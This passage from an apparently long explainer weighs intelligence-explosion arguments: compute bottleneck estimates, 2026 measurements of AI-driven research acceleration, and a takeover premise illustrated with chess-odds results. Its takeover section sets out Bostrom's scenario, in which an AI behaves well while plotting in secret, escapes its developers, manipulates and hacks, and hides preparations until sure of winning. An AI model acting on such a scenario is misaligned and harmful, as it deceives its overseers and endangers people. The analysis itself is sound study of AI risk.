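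Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. Ho and Whitfill applied the middle case to their own estimates of r. Giving computing power a weight of two-thirds reduces each estimate to a third of its value, which puts all of them below 1.

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that there is a good chance a shortage of computing power would not slow the process until its late stages. The maximum speed-up depends very strongly on σ. If σ is about 0.83 instead of 0.5, the formula with equal weights allows unlimited labour to speed up research 32-fold, which matches the essay's figure of about 30. At that pace, one year would bring as much progress as thirty years did before, but the pace would not last. If β is 0.5, growth would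 return to its starting rate once software had become about 900 times as efficient. That gain might still be enough for premise 2.

### Evidence from four companies

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. The data included staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the computing power each company used for training. They used these data to examine how companies responded to prices. If researchers become more expensive relative to computing power, and computing power can do some of their work, companies will buy more computing power per employee. In the model, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to computing prices raises computing power per employee by σ percent.

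This gave an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which makes labour and computing power strong substitutes. But Whitfill and Wu suspected that raw computing power was the wrong measure. Leading models keep growing, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. In a second version, they replaced computing power with the number of such experiments a company could run. Better software does not raise this number, because it improves the efficiency of experiments and of the largest training run equally. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

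The two versions give different results because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. If computing power is the input, they were shifting towards something that had become cheaper, as buyers do with substitutes. If large experiments are the input, their price rose even faster than wages, because the experiments grew faster than computing got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on them, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

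The second version is closer to how researchers describe their work, but the data for it are worse. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixes the number of large experiments at the same value for every company in every year, so the method cannot detect a company running more experiments with fewer staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took about 90 percent of research and development computing and final training runs took 10 percent. An error in the ratio would not matter if the ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

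Ho and Whitfill would rather run experiments, for example by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many advances they make. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method, which is to ask managers at AI companies how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

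Cunningham and colleagues, who are mostly economists, tried to find out how close AI is to "self-sustaining acceleration". By this they mean that AI speeds up its own progress even if nobody adds more human labour or computing power. In their model it happens if the following product is greater than 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better software

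They set the first number at 1 because software efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In past data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 goes with a gain of 6.5 points, and they assume better software has the same effect. The product then exceeds 1 if each extra point increases research effort by more than about 15 percent (1/6.5).

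Only a rough estimate of the actual increase was available. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is too high. They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it has been getting stronger.

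The conclusion is sensitive to the first number. The estimates of software progress they list range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with everything else unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would exceed it.

Acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that need equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, the total needed would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the work that suit it and progress then slows until it can improve the rest. They also think acceleration is more likely at first in skills a computer can check, such as coding and parts of mathematics, and that it might not reach the skills most of the economy depends on.

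Better algorithms may also be of little use without bigger computers. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Once A is larger than T, further improvements in A add nothing until T grows. They note that large runs could have benefited more simply because researchers who expected ever larger computers had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small ones.

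More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and so relieves the compute bottleneck. This feedback loop is slower than the one through software because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Thorstad on growth assumptions

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the claim that intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. In Bostrom's 2014 model, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and that a period of fast growth is not enough. A well-known 1960 model of world population fitted past growth but implied an infinite population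 by 2026.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because companies kept spending more, while the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold.

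The growth model already includes this effect as β, so what matters is its size. Thorstad's semiconductor example is a good way to estimate it. If productivity fell 18-fold while the pace stayed the same, research effort must have risen about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. At a doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years, which makes r about 5. If transistors had been able to do the research themselves, and nobody had needed to build factories, that value of r would have implied an explosion.

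The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu similarly argue that growth in a whole economy can become explosive despite diminishing returns if the returns diminish slowly enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* replies that their result requires several very strong assumptions, including that the spread of knowledge can fully make up for diminishing returns to other inputs.

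Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil, in which exponential growth in computing power brought at best linear gains in performance. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

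This limits the size of an explosion more than its shape. If each doubling of S adds the same amount of ability and the doublings come faster and faster, ability still accelerates, but the total gain may be modest. On the figures Cunningham and colleagues use, a thousandfold rise in software efficiency adds about 45 points to the capabilities index, a little under three times the gap between the Claude models of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. That would be a large advance, but it is hard to say whether it would put AI as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

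Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not shown it to be likely, though he does not claim it is physically impossible. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, which supports his argument. But premise 2 only requires AI that greatly exceeds the best humans, which might take much less growth than the explosion he questions.

### Chollet on environment and culture

Chollet's 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* rejects the idea that a mind could become more and more powerful by redesigning itself. It argues that intelligence develops through a body, an environment and a culture, and cannot go far beyond what they support. Children who grow up without human contact do not acquire most human abilities, though they have human brains. Most of what a modern adult can do depends on language, books, tools and institutions that other people made. On this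 view, a better brain would soon be limited by its surroundings, and only civilisation as a whole can improve itself recursively. Chollet adds that civilisation has done so for centuries without exploding, since science progresses at a steady pace even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

His point about surroundings is a good reply to the idea of a lone genius machine, but it applies less well to language models, which take in much of human culture during training and can run as thousands of copies that share what they learn. Some machines have also gone beyond the culture that produced them. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned Go only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because the program had the exact rules and could play millions of games quickly, while tests outside software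 can take months or years.

The history of science is weak evidence either way. The growth model predicts that an ever larger number of human scientists will make steady progress, whether r is above or below 1. Scientific discoveries have not automatically produced more scientists, so science has never had the feedback that would make r decisive.

### One runaway project or many

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky argued that it could, because fairly small changes to the brain had let humans pull far ahead of other apes, and a machine that could rewrite its own design might make a rapid series of such changes before anyone else caught up. Hanson answered that large gains usually come from many small innovations, which different groups make and then trade or copy. A project that relied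 on its own discoveries would be competing with everyone else's combined discoveries. He also argued that farming and industry had each greatly sped up economic growth without letting one small team take over the world.

In the growth model, if two projects both follow the r = 1.5 column of the table and one starts six months after the other, the leader's software is about 1.4 times as efficient as the second project's when the second project starts. Half a year before the leader reaches the theoretical limit, its software is 16 times as efficient. With r = 0.67, the ratio shrinks over time instead. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore requires an r above 1 and a leader that keeps its discoveries to itself, which the model assumes.

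So far the evidence favours Hanson. The best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored nearly the same on the first two ARC tests in autumn 2026, which would be surprising if one company's early lead were already compounding. But a lead should compound in this way only once AI does most of the research. Hanson's argument is also more relevant to premise 3 than to premise 2, because many competing projects could still produce superintelligence between them, and might do so sooner than a single project. Chalmers noted that in a world with many such projects, other advanced systems might be able to restrain a dangerous new one.

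### Training on a model's own output

An AI that tries to improve itself by learning only from its own output may get worse. For example, suppose you draw 100 numbers from a bell curve, fit a new bell curve to them by the standard maximum-likelihood method, draw 100 numbers from the new curve, and repeat. Each round reduces the expected variance (the measure of spread) by 1 percent, because a sample tends to miss the extremes. After 100 rounds, about 37 percent of the original variance is left. Language models can lose rare words and unusual ideas in a similar way, which researchers call model collapse. Including the original data in each round of training prevents the most severe losses.

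Information theory sets a more general limit, which is that a system cannot gain new information about the world just by processing its own output. It needs information from outside, and a reliable check on its output is enough to provide some. For example, a model might write 100 attempted proofs, of which a proof checker accepts one, and developers then train the model on that one. Although the model wrote all of its new training data, the checker supplied the information about which attempt was right.

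Experience with language models fits this account. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-training works where answers can be checked, as in code and mathematics, and degrades otherwise. They cite earlier work in which language models mostly failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. In a study of literary translation, models that revised drafts improved the style more than the accuracy. Nearly all the surveyed papers describe systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. Chen and colleagues think the main danger lies in systems that also change the standard, which very few of the papers describe.

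Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a system can get better at its tasks for many rounds while the procedure that improves it stays the same. Its gains are then no evidence that it has become better at producing further gains, and errors can build up from one round to the next. The growth model assumes this problem doesn't arise, because it treats every improvement in software as more research labour.

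Some parts of AI research can be checked. A developer can measure whether a new training method reaches the same score with less computing power, so AI systems can learn from trying out such methods. But each check is an experiment, and if it must be run at close to the scale of the largest models, limits on computing power also limit this learning. The choice of which problems to work on is harder to check, and Chen and colleagues identify it as the bottleneck that still requires human involvement.

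## How much AI research AI now does, and what researchers expect

In 2026, outside evaluators and some AI companies began publishing measurements of how much AI research AI systems now do. The results depend heavily on whether they come from standard tests, real research tasks or the overall pace of progress.

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The best-known measure is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long a skilled human needs for the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the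 results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model should complete 80 percent of half-hour tasks, 50 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the AI works, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that a model can do half of everything people do in that time. For example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals are new to each task, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knew the project might need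 much less time.

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

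The tasks behind the first estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Once a model completes most of them, the fitted curve reaches 50 percent success at a length beyond the longest task, where there are no data. In May 2026 METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

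The other difficulty, which money does not solve, is that a computer can mark METR's standard tasks but not much of real research. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. For its November update, METR therefore added tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but such tasks don't yield a time horizon that can be compared with the 27-hour figure.

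### What agents do inside OpenAI

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a human in the research organisation worked. That figure includes time spent on ideas that fail, so it doesn't measure how much useful work the agents do.

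OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The type of task mattered as much as the length, and agents succeeded at 79 percent of requests to monitor training runs but only 25 percent of requests to write the code that runs finished models for users.

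Researchers are using agents much more. The median researcher's daily AI use, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 by the time of the November report. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reach up to $23,000 a day.

A success rate of 46 percent on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a time horizon of two or three hours on real work, about a tenth of METR's figure. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits forecasts that extend METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80 percent reliability. Extrapolating from METR's data gives the best models of September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (implying a horizon of about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate for Google's (about 9 minutes). When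 Naam uses the same models for both horizons, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

Part of this gap comes from how the two sides measure. METR times people who are new to a task, while a task inside OpenAI may depend on knowledge that its staff have and the agent lacks. Real requests can be vague or impossible, an objection Naam discusses, whereas a tester can remove a broken task. OpenAI also used an AI system to judge which tasks succeeded and to estimate how long a person would have needed. Even so, these differences are unlikely to explain all of a 33-fold gap, and OpenAI's figures are more relevant to the question of who does AI research.

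### From finished tasks to faster progress

Suppose AI makes 80 percent of the work in a project instantaneous and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 20. It goes five times faster and no more, however good AI becomes at the 80 percent. If AI does a share a of the work and does it s times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work on a project 10 times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times as fast. To double a project's speed, AI has to eliminate at least half of the work.

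Failed attempts reduce the gain further. For example, if an agent completes a three-hour task 46 percent of the time, a researcher who needs half an hour to check the result, and does the whole task by hand when the agent fails, spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. The researcher therefore works only 1.4 times as fast as without the agent.

The amount of code that researchers write is a poor guide to progress for a related reason. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, examined figures on Anthropic's code output and pointed out that if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise even the output of code only so far. One reader worked through a case where researchers spent half their time on other things, and found that useful code could at most double. A bigger increase would suggest that the bottleneck is less strict or that much of the extra code has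 little value. Another reader described the second situation from experience, saying that a team can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

The formula can also underestimate the effect of AI, because it assumes that people keep doing the same work. When work takes less of their time, researchers can try ideas that were not worth the effort before. OpenAI found that its researchers were each running more experiments in August than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a great deal, so agents may not account for all of the increase. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and thinks computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles shrink.

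### A controlled trial of developers

The most reliable way to measure the effect of AI is a randomized trial. METR ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer on those tasks, though they had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

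That trial used tools from early 2025, when the time horizon was about an hour, so its result no longer describes how much AI helps programmers. METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers were unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most, so leaving them out would make it look less useful than it is.

The trial remains good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) cited research of this kind when it criticised a staff survey that Anthropic used in a risk report, and also objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic's staff may also have misjudged the fourfold productivity gain they reported, which Cunningham and colleagues used to assess how close AI research is to sustaining its own acceleration.

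### The estimate for Anthropic

The most direct attempt to measure the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

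The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

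METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would make it about 1.8 times as fast. METR called this judgement substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

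The result surprised some people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement). Mowshowitz adds that outsiders could have missed the acceleration because it becomes clear only when the models Anthropic used internally are included. Someone who looks only at public models could see a single jump in the spring and an otherwise unchanged pace.

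### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven of the participants worked at leading AI companies, four used to, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether AI would automate AI research, what might hinder it, whether companies would keep such systems to themselves, and what governments should do.

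Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally runs whole projects. They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path of gradual improvement, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five.

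Each group explained the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched several confident predictions of failure turn out to be wrong. One academic said that talking about an intelligence explosion could make a person look like "a crackpot" at a university, which would discourage people from taking the idea seriously whatever its merits. Sceptics replied that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they need investors. Company interviewees acknowledged that believers are more likely to take jobs there.

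Only about one in seven of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited agreed to take part, and many were invited because they had worked on the subject, so the counts can't be read as the opinion of AI researchers in general. A much larger survey, which Katja Grace's group AI Impacts ran in 2023, asked researchers about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. A little over half of those who answered thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being right. Both studies came before the measurements of 2026, so the researchers answered without that evidence.

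### Sceptics of self-improvement

El Louadi argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025) that no system had shown sustained, open-ended and autonomous self-improvement. Experiments had produced modest gains that levelled off after a cycle or two, and human researchers had devised every major new design. El Louadi added that progress had followed smooth trends with no sign of sudden acceleration, and that companies were spending more for smaller gains. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6.

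The last argument is weak, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so yearly gains had to shrink as models approached that limit. The claim about smooth trends has held up poorly, since METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, a month before El Louadi finished the paper. But the central claim still holds if "autonomous" means without people. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to train a larger model. In the six months before its September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

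The computer scientist Cal Newport objected in 2026 that people use the term "self-improvement" in place of a technical account of how a machine would become superintelligent. This is a fair criticism of Good's original argument, which goes from a machine that can design machines to an intelligence explosion without describing any of the designs. It is less fair to the work of 2026, since OpenAI can say that its agents write code, watch training runs, fix faulty infrastructure and analyse experiments. But knowing which tasks go faster doesn't tell us which discovery would produce a mind far beyond ours. The growth models don't tell us either, because they represent every discovery as an increase in a single number.

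Some researchers specifically doubt that AI can choose problems worth working on. Fifteen of the people Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought that AI could easily produce ideas, but that it was difficult to tell good ones from bad. One doctoral student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while a model trained on many examples tends to learn what is typical.

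The limited evidence available supports them. METR's staff found no AI-designed test worth using, and high-level planning made up only a tiny fraction of the text that agents wrote at OpenAI. But the second finding is weak evidence, because a decision about what to study may take one sentence to write, while the resulting program takes thousands of lines. If choosing problems took 10 percent of researchers' time and stayed entirely human, research could still go ten times faster. The quality of the choices may matter more than the time they take. A company with unlimited computing power could let agents try every idea, but chips are scarce, so bad experiments use computing power that better ones need.

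### Telling an explosion from faster progress

Anthropic wrote in its regulatory filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra (2026) adds in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

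Faster progress becomes an explosion only if the speedup compounds. Suppose research now goes twice as fast as before, so that 12 months produce what used to take two years. If the speed stays there, each further two years' worth of progress also takes 12 months. If each such advance instead doubles the speed, the next takes six months and the one after that three, much as in Yudkowsky's example of ever faster computers. The two cases look the same for the first 12 months, and the record since October 2025 is only a little longer than that.

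METR's horizon does not settle the matter. A constant doubling time of 3.6 months is very fast growth, but in an explosion the doubling time should keep shrinking. The doubling time has roughly halved since early 2025, but this is partly because developers began to train models by trial and error on tasks that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds an acceleration on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such training works best. It finds no comparable acceleration on a test in which models had no outside tools, though there was too little earlier data to be sure.

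Companies have also kept adding chips, which would speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Showing an explosion would therefore require evidence that the pace keeps rising by more than the added computing power and staff can explain. METR's assessment comes closest, and it supports one increase, at one company, mostly due to AI. That is recursive self-improvement with people still involved, and it goes beyond what El Louadi thought the evidence showed in 2025. Nobody has yet observed the second and third increases that would make it an explosion. The case for an explosion would be much stronger if METR repeated its assessment in late 2027 and found progress at four times the old rate, without a matching rise in computing power.

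## The argument that superior intelligence brings control

Premise 3 of the takeover argument is that a superintelligence could gain control of society even if humans resisted. Its defenders usually argue that control depends on a few skills, and that an AI that was good enough at one of them could acquire the rest.

### Cognitive superpowers

In his 2014 book, Bostrom named six such skills "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists what an AI could do with each:

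- intelligence amplification: make itself more intelligent
- strategizing: reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation: win support, and talk its way out of human control
- hacking: steal computers, money and infrastructure
- technology research: create weapons and means of surveillance
- economic productivity: earn money to spend on the takeover

An AI that was good only at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. The notes to *Superintelligence 8* suggest other ways an AI could use one skill to gain others. An AI that excelled at manipulation could get human researchers to improve it. One that excelled at hacking or business could raise enough money to hire researchers, and hiring takes only ordinary social skills. An AI that excelled at technology research could also raise money by selling what it developed.

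Bostrom's scenario has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main source of its own improvements and develops the superpowers it lacked. Next it plans in secret while behaving well, and escapes from its developers if necessary. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that nobody can oppose it.

Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. This makes premise 3 almost true by definition, because a system that can out-plan every government, army and company put together will probably beat them. It is less clear whether an AI could become that capable before people reacted. When readers of the guide discussed an AI that traded so well that it came to own a large share of the world's assets, one replied that governments would close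 the stock markets first.

An AI that succeeded would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The glossary entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines this as superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". It adds that this depends on the situation, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. People disagree about whether the United States had such an advantage in 1945. It alone had atomic bombs, but it had only a few, and the Soviet Union had just survived enormous losses. An AI could also cause a catastrophe without a decisive strategic advantage, for example by destroying both humanity and itself.

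The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power. Davis answered that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect, and asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. A defender of Bostrom can reply that the AI in his scenario invents things, which elephants don't do.

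### Predicting the winner without the moves

People who doubt premise 3 often ask how exactly an AI would win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer that nobody needs to know this to predict that it would win. In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish. You would have to play at least as well as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that you will lose. They argue that as an AI becomes more intelligent, its actions likewise become harder to predict while their results become easier to predict.

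The rules of chess determine which moves lead to a win, but people cannot work out most of the consequences. A stronger player knows more of them, so a surprising move from that player is evidence that you have missed something.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands a detailed plan, because refuting one plan does not rule out others. But it assumes that the AI is the stronger player. We know this for chess from a huge number of games, but there is no such record of AI systems fighting whole societies. A Lawfare review of the book calls its thesis unproven, partly because Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle whether a hostile AI would succeed.

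The comparison also suggests that an AI could win despite obvious weaknesses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges, even though it can beat any human. According to *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an AI needs only to make slightly better and more consistent decisions than any combination of people opposing it. A small edge adds up over a long contest. A player with a 55 percent chance of winning each round, independently of the others, wins a match of 101 rounds about 84 percent of the time.

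But if everything depends on one round, the same player has only a 55 percent chance of winning. One reader who commented on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that a struggle for world domination is more like a single round. Events in the real world are so uncertain that greater intelligence may help only on average over a very long time, much as a brilliant person can hardly predict next year's weather better than anyone else.

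Chess differs from such a struggle in three other ways. Its rules are fixed, while in the world an AI could invent a new weapon and a government could ban the sale of chips. Chess players also see the whole board, while an AI could hide its preparations but would have to find out facts that its opponents know and it doesn't. Ball's objections to premise 3 rest largely on the difficulty of finding out such facts. Finally, chess players start with equal material, and there is experimental evidence about this difference.

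### Chess with unequal material

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. titotal is an amateur rated about 1,100 (a master is rated about 2,200) and would have had roughly one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game. When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding blunders and trading pieces at every opportunity. By the usual piece values, titotal began with 39 points against 30. Trading off the bishops and knights left 27 against 18, which made the extra queen a proportionally larger advantage.

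titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too great for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, all the world's armies might oppose it while it still relied on humans for electricity and computers.

Several people working separately from the main project have since adapted another program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games against strong club players and masters, and its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes fast games in which the program gave up its queen for a knight. The table lists these results beside titotal's.

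| Program | Missing material | Human side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | queen | amateur, about 1,100 | human won about 90% |
| Stockfish | two bishops | same | human won about 50% |
| Stockfish | rook | same | human won about 2% |
| Leela | rook, slow games | average rating 2,166 | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Leela | rook, fast games | top-50 grandmasters, average 2,714 | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
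| Leela | queen for knight, fast games | grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |

When Leela starts a fast game without its queen, a human now needs to be almost an international master to break even. The short time limit may explain part of the difference from titotal's result, but it also matters that Leela is tuned to keep the position complicated until its opponent makes a mistake. A program can therefore overcome a larger handicap once someone adapts it to fallible opponents.

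Humans do much better with more time. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast games and 2,321 in slow ones, though it moved quickly in both. Even in the slow games, every human who won had an accuracy score of at least 97 percent, as measured by Stockfish. Extra material is also worth more to players who know how to use it, which is why titotal's father, a strong player, often won their games without a queen when titotal was a child.

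No one can say whether humanity's lead in resources would be a small advantage, like an extra pawn in chess, or a large one, like an extra queen. The AI might also choose when the conflict begins. One reader told titotal that a superintelligence would not let people discover the conflict until it was sure of winning. Whether premise 3 holds therefore depends partly on how well people can detect an AI's preparations, and on how much it can acquire in secret.

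### The advantages of copies

Grace objects that humans came to dominate other species by sharing and accumulating discoveries, not through individual intelligence. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average American today who can order drinks from across the oceans. By this argument, an AI slightly more intelligent than any human should not be expected to out-invent a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann joined it.

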